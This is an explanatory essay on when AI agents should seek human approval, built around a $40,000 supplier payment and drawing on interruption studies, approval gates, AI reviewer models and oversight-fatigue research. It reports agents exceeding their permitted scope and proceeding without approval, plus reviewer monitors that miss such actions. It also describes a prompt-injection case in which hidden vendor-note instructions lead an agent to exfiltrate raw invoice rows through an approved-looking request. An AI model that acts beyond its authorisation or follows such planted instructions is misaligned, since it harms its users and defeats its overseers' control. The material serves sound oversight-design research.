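Wiberg and Whittaker expected busy people to make the caller responsible for the call, because that would leave them less to remember. They made "I am available in X minutes" the default, and the system returned to it after every negotiation. Participants still chose "I'll call you back" in 64% of replies, "Call me back" in 29%, and the default in 7%.

The main reason they gave was control. They weren't sure how busy they would be at the agreed time, and if they made the call themselves, they could be sure they were free when it started. They also felt an obligation, which they compared to email and voicemail, where one person makes the first attempt and the other owes a reply.

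The researchers had also expected people to put calls off until after the experiment so they could use the breaks to go over their notes, but most didn't. Wiberg and Whittaker report that 47% of replies proposed talking within five minutes. (The true figure may be higher, since they also report 14% of replies between 5 and 20 minutes and 22% at 20 minutes or more, which would leave 64%.) Some participants didn't want calls to pile up, but the researchers say a more important reason was that people didn't want to seem rude.

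Participants avoided times 5 to 20 minutes away because they couldn't predict whether they would be free then. They knew whether they were busy now and when they would definitely be free later, but they didn't know when their current activity would end. One participant said it would be embarrassing to promise to be available in 20 minutes and then still be in a meeting. Asking people when they will be free is therefore not a sure way to find out, because they have to forecast it too. They may be least confident about the time just after their current task, which is often when the other person would most like to talk.

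### The argument from situated availability

Wiberg and Whittaker call availability "highly situated", meaning that it depends on the particular occasion. Their objection to both manual status settings and automatic detection comes down to a short argument:

1. Whether someone is available depends on who is asking and why.
2. A fixed state, such as "busy" or "free", cannot encode that.
3. So a system that reads a state leaves out part of what decides the answer.

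The best numbers on the caller's influence come from *The Importance of "who" and "what" in Interruption Management* (Grandhi, Laws and colleagues, 2008). For about a week each, 38 students and employees carried phones that showed a short survey after every incoming call, 1,201 calls in all. In 834 cases the person had deliberately answered or ignored the call and named at least one influence on the decision. The caller's identity influenced 87.4% of these decisions and was the only influence in 49.5%. The person's activity, location or companions influenced 43%, and their state of mind influenced 34.9%.

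These figures probably exaggerate the importance of the caller, though the effect is too large for exaggeration to account for all of it. The study has no record of calls that went straight to voicemail, typically because the phone was off. People who turn off their phones for a meeting are unavailable because of the meeting, whoever calls. Circumstances also mattered more when people ignored calls. Activity, location or company was the sole influence on 23% of decisions to ignore a call, compared with 6.3% of decisions to answer one.

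There is less evidence that the reason for the call matters in the same way. In the corridor, people usually agreed to talk before they heard the reason. When people in the phone study had identified the caller, they answered 35.4% of the calls partly to find out what they were about. Recipients who don't yet know the reason can't base their decision to answer on it, but it can affect what they do next. *"User Interfaces" and the Social Negotiation of Availability* (Aoki and Woodruff, 2004) argues that willingness to talk depends on a "jointly evolving understanding" of what both people need. Someone may answer, learn what the caller wants and then decide whether to continue, and a considerate caller who hears reluctance may cut the call short.

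The argument is weakest where it moves from a fixed state to automatic systems in general, because a system can take account of who is calling. *Experiences with the Design, Fielding, and Evaluation of a Real-Time Communications Agent*, by Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, describes one such system, Bestcom-ET, which Microsoft employees used in 2003. Users gave groups of callers a low, medium or high priority, or the right to break through at any time. They also rated the disruption a call would cause as low, medium or high in situations such as giving a PowerPoint presentation or attending a meeting with certain people. A call went through if its priority was at least as high as the current disruption rating.

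Some groups, such as the people in the user's next meeting, updated automatically, so the system could roughly guess why someone was calling. If it blocked a call, it could check both people's calendars and offer the caller a list of other times. Bestcom-ET handled 2,236 calls, putting 1,705 through and sending 531 to voicemail. Of the blocked calls, 351 came from medium-priority callers when an interruption was rated highly disruptive. Those callers would have got through if the rating had been medium.

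Horvitz and colleagues don't report how many of the 531 blocked calls the recipients would have wanted to take, so the figures show that such a system can work in daily use but not whether it blocked the right calls. Users rated the rescheduling feature, the part closest to negotiation, 1.97 out of 3 for usefulness. This was the second-lowest score of any feature, though only 29 people knew it well enough to rate it. Still, the system shows that a designer can build a model that accounts for how availability depends on who is asking.

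A more radical version of the critique would reject this reply. Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, argues that designers wrongly treat context as information that they can list in advance, that stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that is separate from the activity it surrounds. He says people produce context as they interact, which makes it "an achievement, rather than an observation". If that is right, giving Bestcom-ET more categories of caller would not solve the problem, because the two people settle what matters only as they deal with each other. But this objection is conceptual, and a designer cannot use it to estimate how often a model with good inputs would choose a bad moment.

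In the critics' own data, people also read availability before they negotiate it. In one of Wiberg and Whittaker's recordings, a man on his way to the copying room saw the academic talking to someone in the hallway and walked on. A couple of minutes later he found the academic alone in the office and asked, "Are you busy now?" Nardi and colleagues likewise found that people checked who was online before sending a message. Wiberg and Whittaker timed negotiations from the first request, so they presumably didn't count it as an attempt when someone looked in and left without a word. Their 93% success rate may be due as much to people choosing their moments well as to what they said or did afterwards.

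A defender of negotiation could reply that the looking was part of an exchange. As the man passed in the hallway, the academic's companion glanced at him and then turned back to the conversation, which the man could have taken as a "not now". That is a fair reading of the recording, but if every glance counts as negotiation, a camera that detects two people talking picks up some of the same evidence, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

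Wiberg and Whittaker accept much of this. They say that managing availability requires awareness of what the other person is doing, and suggest that automatic sensing could help callers choose less disruptive times. In their 2004 paper, Aoki and Woodruff assume that forecasts of availability will be partly effective and could give a system a starting point. But Wiberg and Whittaker reject letting a system turn calls away by itself, because it might turn away an emergency. They want the recipient to decide about each call. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also wanted systems to negotiate, but only after predictions had ruled out the worst moments. So in practice, the two sides disagree about whether a person should hear of a request at all during those moments.

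### The 10:40 payment as a negotiation

The agent with the $40,000 payment is in one of those moments, since its overseer is presenting until 11:30. An agent that relied on prediction might say nothing until the presentation ended. On the negotiated view, that would repeat the mistake of the visitors who respected the manager's closed door, because the overseer may be leaving for the airport at 11:30 or may have been waiting all morning to release this payment.

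The agent would instead send a silent message at 10:40, and it should include more information than the Negotiator did. Grandhi and Jones (2015), in *Knock, knock! Who's there?*, found that people were better at predicting the value of an interruption when they knew more about the incoming call. Colleagues can often guess what a call is about from the caller's name, but an agent that handles all of a company's purchasing has the same name whether it wants approval for $50 or $40,000. The message should therefore give the supplier, the amount and the deadline, and ask when the overseer could look at the request.

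The overseer could then approve the payment, name a time, or reply "I'll come back to you". Judging by the Negotiator experiment, many people would prefer to come back to it themselves, so the application should make that as easy as approving. If the screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", a busy person must either decide hastily or not answer. One Negotiator user asked for a button to put off a caller without naming a time, and an overseer might want the same during a presentation.

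If the overseer proposed 15:00, the agent would reply that the payment is due at 14:00 and suggest 13:30. If the overseer said 11:30, the agent would treat that as an estimate, because people are bad at predicting when their current activity will end. It would also keep track of the arrangement, since Negotiator users had trouble remembering the calls they had promised to make.

The agent may well get no reply at 10:40. A negotiation took about 26 seconds even with a tool designed for speed, and someone speaking to an audience can't easily spare that. The message would still be waiting when the overseer picked up the phone after the presentation, but until then the lack of a reply could mean that the overseer had not seen it, had put it off or did not intend to approve the payment.

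## The case for letting the consequences of the action decide

On a third view, the consequences of the payment determine whether the agent must ask. Nobody has given the agent permission to send $40,000, so it may not send it, regardless of why the overseer hasn't replied. The overseer's schedule affects only how long the request waits.

The argument is that approval gives an agent authority it didn't have before, whereas prediction and negotiation treat the request only as an interruption to be timed well. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, already restricts what agents can do, but it keeps human confirmation for high-risk actions because an identifiable person has to authorise them. It records who confirmed the action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied. A forecast that the overseer will be free at 11:30 doesn't provide that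 authorisation or record, and an unapproved payment is just as risky when the overseer is busy.

At least one company, OpenTable, can let a staff shortage affect when its agents escalate. Someone who thinks the consequences of the action should decide would object that a shortage doesn't make a wrong decision any less harmful.

### Five tests for the payment

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common form of approval gate that applies standing rules first and leaves a person to decide whatever the rules don't settle. The framework sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. Other designs also account for how far an action reaches, how unusual it is and whether the user wanted it.

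The payment is hard to reverse. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need to contact people, gives transferring funds and deleting a database as examples of irreversible actions. A bank can sometimes recover a transfer, but the company can't rely on that. The agent can, however, prepare the payment by checking the invoice and filling in the form without committing anyone to anything.

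A single payment has a narrow scope because the money goes once to one supplier. Changing the supplier's saved account number would move no money, but it would redirect every later payment. Judged by its consequences, the change needs approval more than the payment does.

Most companies would want a signature for a cost of $40,000. They need a limit on the running total as well as on each payment, because eight payments of $5,000 could each pass the payment limit and still add up to the same amount. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly lets the software that coordinates the agents call for a manual review when costs build up.

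You can't tell from the amount alone whether the payment is novel. If the agent has paid this supplier about $40,000 every month, the payment is routine unless the account number is new.

The last test is whether the overseer wanted this invoice paid. An instruction to settle all outstanding invoices leaves it unclear whether to pay one that a colleague is disputing. Under A2H, an agent contacts a person when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold. This doesn't help when the agent is confident but wrong, because it will act without asking.

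The tests can give conflicting results. A routine monthly payment passes on novelty and intent but fails on reversibility and cost. In A2H, any one trigger is enough to require approval, so the agent would have to ask at 10:40 regardless of what the overseer was doing.

### International guidance and the EU AI Act

Policy documents mostly recommend the same approach. After an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society in 13 countries published a consensus on research priorities, with a companion report on AI agents. They accept that people cannot approve every action in a long task. They recommend requiring human decisions at set points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and would relax these requirements for agents that prove reliable.

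Singapore's own governance framework lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and limits set by the user. These triggers are close to the five tests and don't include the overseer's availability. The overlap shows wide agreement on the criteria, but it isn't evidence that action-by-action approval works. Contributors to the consensus themselves report that approval fatigue is already straining this kind of approval.

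Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, but only of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it, and stop it safely.

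Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. There, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

A 2026 amendment gave companies more time to prepare for Article 14 of the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that pays suppliers probably falls under neither annex, so the company would have to set its own rules.

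### When every step is allowed but the result is not

A gate that applies these tests to one action at a time can let through a series of steps that together do something the user prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user has an agent check supplier invoices and tells it to share only the summary totals with an outside auditor. The agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an overseer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

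The $40,000 payment could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent updated the supplier's bank details from an email at 9:15, matched the invoice at 10:00 and prepared the payment at 10:40. Each step is ordinary bookkeeping, but if the email was fraudulent, the money will go to a thief. The approver can't tell this from a request that shows only the supplier's name and the amount.

Hossain and colleagues built software that records every tool call and, for each file the agent creates, the origins of everything that went into it. Before a consequential action, the software compares the combined effect of the steps with the user's original instructions and classes the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. The overseer sees the original restriction word for word, the exact action, and one sentence on the combined effect (for example, that the attachment contains data built from raw invoice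 rows), but not the software's verdict.

The researchers tested this screen on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The third and fourth interfaces showed the same facts but arranged them differently.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
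| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by another 10 out of 120 with the new arrangement, but after statistical adjustment the plausible range ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer to 3.8 more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 out of 30. Overseers in real jobs would also see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and might be less alert.

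The software did better when it could block actions itself. In 240 runs with planted attacks, two small AI models carried out 110 unsafe actions without the block and 13 with it. The number of legitimate tasks they finished fell slightly, from 214 to 206 out of 240. However, these results relied on a complete record of the agent's actions. When one of the agents left only a partial record, the software caught 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%. It also blocked so many uncertain actions that the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks. A purchasing agent that works across email, a bank's website and accounting software may well leave a partial record.

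### A second model as the first reviewer

If the need for approval depends on an action's consequences, a second AI model can judge many actions and refer only the difficult cases to a human. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built this into their coding agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version with three tiers of actions. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to a reviewing model, which makes a quick judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged.

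The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The reviewer's default rules cover irreversible deletion, weakened security, data sent to outside services, and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

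OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

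After a denial, the user can approve only one retry of that exact action, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. The reviewer can still refuse the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The two companies published the following error rates.

| Reviewer | Test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
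| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% missed |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% missed |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% denied |

The tests differ too much to show which product is safer. The 17% is also based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

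People may do much worse. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them careless, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a $40,000 payment seems to belong in the same category.

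The reviewers did far worse in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where the tasks deliberately left the limits of the agent's permission vague. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits, compared with 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% for Codex. But 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so the reviewers could hardly have enforced them.

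When the researchers added a statement of the limits to each request, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using stronger reviewing models had not consistently improved the results. Agents that received the statement at the start proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 tasks. The researchers wrote these statements from the answer key, so a real user's rules would be less complete. For the purchasing agent, a similar standing rule might allow payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers, using only account numbers that a person has verified.

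Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action separately from how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always on the grounds that they were small, contained or reversible.

Reversibility and cost measure harm, but an action can be harmless and still not be permitted. This is a problem for anyone who defends the consequence view by appealing to authority. A company can use reversibility and cost to decide which actions need a signature, but once it has decided, the agent shouldn't be able to skip the signature because it expects little harm.

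### Delays and floods of requests

A rule that ignores the overseer's schedule can cause missed deadlines and overload the overseer. If the overseer goes straight from the presentation to the airport, the payment will miss its deadline. And if the company's agents prepare 60 large payments in a day, the overseer will get 60 requests, even with little time to read them. *Agent-Native Applications* acknowledges that people review less well when they get requests too often or are under time pressure.

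A defender can reply to the objection about delay that lateness is one of the consequences to be weighed. Suppose missing the 14:00 deadline costs $200 and a wrong payment loses the full $40,000. If the overseer would catch any error, waiting past the deadline is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 0.5% chance that the payment is wrong. Sometimes waiting is more dangerous than acting, as when an agent needs to shut down a server that is leaking customer data. The company can give permission for such actions in advance. In either case, the agent doesn't need to know where the overseer is, as long as the approval gate holds for the whole wait.

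The weakness in this reply is that it assumes the overseer catches every error. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a short description caught 45% of the unsafe requests. At that rate, the chance of a wrong payment would have to exceed 1.1% to justify the wait. At the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, it would have to exceed 3.7%. Neither group was reviewing payments, so these figures are only illustrative. But an overseer who taps "approve" between two slides might do no better than the testers, and a hurried approval gives the company little protection. If so, the overseer's circumstances affect how useful the approval is as well as how long it takes to get.

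Automated review is the main way to deal with too many approval requests. In OpenAI's example, it cut 720 interruptions to three because nearly all of the 720 were routine. But if the company wants a person to sign every payment above its limit, a reviewing model can reject the suspicious ones, and a person still has to sign the rest. The company could raise the limit and accept more risk, or appoint a second approver. Otherwise, 60 payments would take the overseer 33 minutes, at the 33 seconds per decision that volunteers took with the best interface. A rule that only determines which payments need a signature also doesn't set the order in which the overseer should read them.

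## The case for rationing the overseer's attention

When a company's agents prepare 60 large payments in a day, people who hold the fourth view think the main problem is deciding which one the overseer should check first. The overseer can read only a limited number of requests properly, so each one takes attention that another may have needed more. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which a supervisor must work out which agents deserve scrutiny.

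A request for approval interrupts the overseer and delays everything else in the queue. Horvitz's expected-cost rule doesn't account for that delay, because it compares only the disruption from one message with the loss from holding that message back.

### Search, work or ask

Wang and colleagues model a batch of tasks, each with its own agent, and one person who oversees them all. Each task lacks one piece of information. In their running example, the agents handle purchases for a manager, and an agent might need to know the longest acceptable delivery time. Records of earlier orders may contain the answer. The agent also has work it can do without the answer, such as adding up what each supplier would charge.

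Time runs in short periods. In each one, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of its independent work, but not both. It can also send the person a question and carry on searching or working until the reply comes. The person is free in any period with probability *a*, and answers at most one question in that period. A central controller makes every choice for all the agents, including which question the person answers next. It tries to minimise the total of four costs:

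- delay, which costs *w* for every period a task remains unfinished, with a higher *w* for more urgent tasks
- searching, which costs *c* per search
- notification, which costs *κ* per question sent, for the interruption
- answering, which costs *η* per answer, for the person's time.

How long an agent should search depends on its chance of success, which falls with each failure. Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and *α* the probability that one search finds an answer that is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

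q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the chance that the answer is in the records, that *k* searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that *k* searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they all miss it. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one failure, the chance is 0.15 ÷ 0.70, or 0.21. It falls to 0.14 after two failures and 0.08 after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer.

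Suppose an agent has sent its question, has no other work left and finds that the person isn't free. Another search is worthwhile if *q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) is greater than the search cost *c*, because a successful search means the person doesn't have to answer and avoids an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and *η* are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, a successful search saves 3 units, and the agent should keep searching until it has failed five times.

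The cost of notifying the person determines when the agent should send the question. If that cost is 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8 units, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

### Why an agent with other work may do better to ask early

Wang and colleagues give an example in which an extra unit of work makes it better to ask early. Each period of delay, each notification and each answer costs 1 unit, and a search costs 0.1. The person is free half the time. The records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search is enough to find out. These figures imply the following expected costs.

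| Agent's remaining work | Search first | Ask first, and search if the person isn't free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no work left loses nothing by searching, and half the time it avoids bothering the person. An agent with a unit of work left must postpone that work to search. If it asks instead and the person is free, it gets the answer while working and finishes the task at the end of the period.

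The saving is only 0.05 units, but the probability that the person has to answer a question rises from 0.5 to 0.75. When the researchers varied the settings and allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of cases. A manager who judged agents by how rarely they asked would therefore penalise some that were using the manager's time well.

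### Why the order depends on the whole queue

Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each question separately, based on its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone, always gives the best order when the person starts with the highest score. They illustrate this with three tasks, in a case where the person is always free, one search is enough to find out whether the records contain an answer, and no agent has other work.

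| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A while B's agent searches. The average loss is then 6.10 units, compared with 6.135 for starting with B. When C joins the queue, the person should start with B, for an average loss of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A. The best order changes, even though A and B haven't, because the person will certainly have to deal with C. If they start with A, they will probably have to answer B as well before they get to C. If they start with B, A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, so they can go straight to C.

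Task C is in the same position as an approval request, which suggests that a single approval request could change which of two clarification questions the overseer should answer first.

A queue containing only approval requests is easier to rank. If the agents can't find any of the answers by searching and have no other work, the person should start with the task whose delay would do the most harm and continue in descending order. The proof that no ranking is optimal depends on agents being able to find some answers themselves, so it matters much less for the 60 payments than for mixed queues.

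### What the pairwise policy saves

The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so a computer can work out the best plan only for small batches. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It starts from the exact loss for each task if it had a person to itself, and for each pair of tasks if they shared one. The extra loss from sharing is the pair's "price of shared attention". For example, suppose only the person can settle either of two tasks, each period of delay adds 4 units of loss for one and 1 for the other, and the person is free half the time. The less urgent task goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2 units.

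The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding these prices to the separate costs of the tasks. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost. The test used 864 simulated batches of three or four tasks, small enough to compare the policy's results with the true optimum.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
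|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Weigh each task's own costs and ignore the others | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

The pairwise policy thus had an 18% to 31% lower cost than three standard rules. But the second row shows that very little of this reduction came from coordinating the agents. A policy that sensibly balanced searching against asking for each task, as if the person had nothing else to do, came within 1.24% of the optimum.

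The saving from coordination, compared with the policy that ignored other tasks, grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Few people ran anything like 48 agents in mid-2026. Johnston and colleagues found it notable that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more at once at some point each week. An agent that looks things up for itself when it should would therefore probably help most overseers more than a clever queue would.

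The researchers also ran the policies with real language-model agents, which chose suppliers from price lists and searched packets of documents for a delivery limit. A script played the manager. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from the timing and order of searches and questions. When the manager was free in only a quarter of the periods and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy cost an average of 11.2% less than the policy that ignored other tasks. Results varied widely across the ten batches, but the average is close to the 9.4% that the mathematical model predicts. When the manager was always free and searching was expensive, both policies asked every question without searching and had identical costs.

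### Interruption budgets

An interruption budget rations attention much more crudely, by capping the number of questions an agent can ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested budgets of one, two and three questions with eight language models. The agents handled customer requests in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the customers and gave details only when an agent asked for them.

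To measure the burden on the customer, the researchers scored each question 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was avoidable. An AI judge did the scoring. A fairly clear and useful question might score 1.4, while a confusing one that the agent could have answered from the customer's file would score nearly 3. To check this measure, two people compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. When they thought one conversation was more tiring, it had the higher score 75% of the time.

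| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept | Cut in cost if mandatory requests count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 86% | 49% | 38% |
| Two | 52% | 92% | 71% | 27% |
| Three | 36% | 94% | 80% | 17% |

Task reward is the benchmark's score for how well the agent did the job. The budgets look very good on that measure, but agents that asked nothing still earned a large part of the reward. The fourth column excludes that part, and by that measure an agent limited to one question lost about half of the reward that asking had added.

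A budget still seems a reasonable tradeoff for a busy customer, because it tends to remove poor questions. Questions after the third yielded 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced their use of the customer's attention by only 16%.

A budget doesn't help an agent choose which questions to ask. The researchers therefore had some agents check each proposed question against a record of what the customer had already said and what the agent had found out. The check reduced attention use by another 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. A similar check without the record removed good and bad questions alike.

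The models also gained very different amounts from asking. In the telecoms tasks, with no limit on asking, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points of reward over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Giving every agent the same allowance would therefore use attention poorly. When three points of reward were deducted for each unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one.

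For approval, the last column of the table matters most. The budget didn't cover identity checks or confirmations required by a company's policy, which together averaged about 3.7 per conversation. Agents with a budget of one asked fewer than one discretionary question on average, so the budget didn't apply to more than four-fifths of their requests. The mandatory confirmations are the closest thing in the study to approval requests.

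Extending the budget to approvals would be dangerous. Once an agent had used up its allowance, it was told to proceed on its best judgement. That may be fine when an agent doesn't know which colour a shopper prefers, but a purchasing agent that treated its fourth payment the same way would send the money without approval. An interruption budget can leave the overseer more time for approvals by removing other questions, but it can't ration the approvals themselves.

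### When more requests make oversight worse

Sending an overseer too many requests may also make their decisions worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying a program. Turan labelled each action as safe, in need of approval or dangerous enough to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Software scored every action for risk and sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer, while the rest went ahead without review.

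The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. Each further request lowers their chance of catching one by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests would have a 70% chance of catching a dangerous action in the 40th request, and a 20% chance from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
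|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the simulated reviewer every action let more danger through than sending about two-thirds of them. But Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) does report that people reviewing agents' code approve more and scrutinise less over time, but this doesn't establish how quickly their judgement declines or whether it recovers after a break, which the simulated reviewer never takes.

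The result must also depend on the order in which the reviewer sees the requests. In Turan's formula, only earlier requests worsen the review of a later one. If the reviewer began with the most dangerous actions, extra requests at the end of the queue couldn't affect earlier decisions, and even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones among them, so reviewing everything would never be worse than reviewing less. In practice, requests arrive throughout the day and nobody can sort them in advance. But when many are waiting at once, as they may be when the overseer comes out of a presentation, putting the riskiest first could give much of the protection that Turan gets from sending fewer requests.

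Reviewers may have good reason to check less even when they aren't tired. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews drafts written by AI. The average wait in the queue is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. If that share rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, the wait becomes nine times as long. Each extra minute spent on one draft therefore delays the rest of the queue more when the team is busier.

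A reviewer who wants to minimise total losses should skip any draft whose probability of error is below θ/(κK). Here θ is the value of the reviewer's time, including the loss from delaying other work, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss if an error gets through. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common and take longer to deal with, so θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316. With κ and K both set at 2, the threshold rises from 0.106 to 0.329. The reviewer would therefore check a draft with a 20% chance of error in the quieter period but skip it in the busier one, even though bad drafts are more common then.

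This is also theory, in which drafts can go through unread. An approval gate forces the overseer to respond to every request, but they can click "approve" without reading it, which has the same effect. The formula suggests where a hurried overseer can sensibly save time. If an error would cost 800 times as much, the threshold is 800 times lower, so they should still read the $40,000 request properly and spend less time on the $50 one.

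### Rationing requests that an agent cannot skip

An agent is not allowed to drop an approval request because the overseer is overloaded, but a company can change the order of the requests, how fast they arrive and how many people review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer at each level of risk. If requests exceed that load, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

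Suppose the overseer can carefully review 40 payments a day. Under this scheme, the company would hold the other 20 until the next day or find a second approver, and no payment would go out unsigned. To check whether 40 is the right number, the company could add known errors to the queue and count how many the overseer catches, as the same framework recommends. Those counts would show how an overseer's accuracy changes over a day, which Turan had to assume.

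Ranking the payments is harder than ranking tasks in Wang and colleagues' model, where the controller already knows how much each task loses in every period of delay and that loss never changes. Delaying the $40,000 payment does no harm until its 14:00 deadline, so at 11:30 a ranking by current loss would put it below any question that was holding up an agent, however trivial. If the overseer answered ten such questions and then left for the airport, the payment would miss its deadline. A usable ranking would therefore have to account for deadlines.

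Somebody also has to supply the figures. If agents rated the urgency of their own requests, every request might sound like an emergency, as the Anthropic engineer complained. A company could instead calculate the cost of delay from the invoice's due date and the supplier's terms, which don't depend on how the agent words its request.

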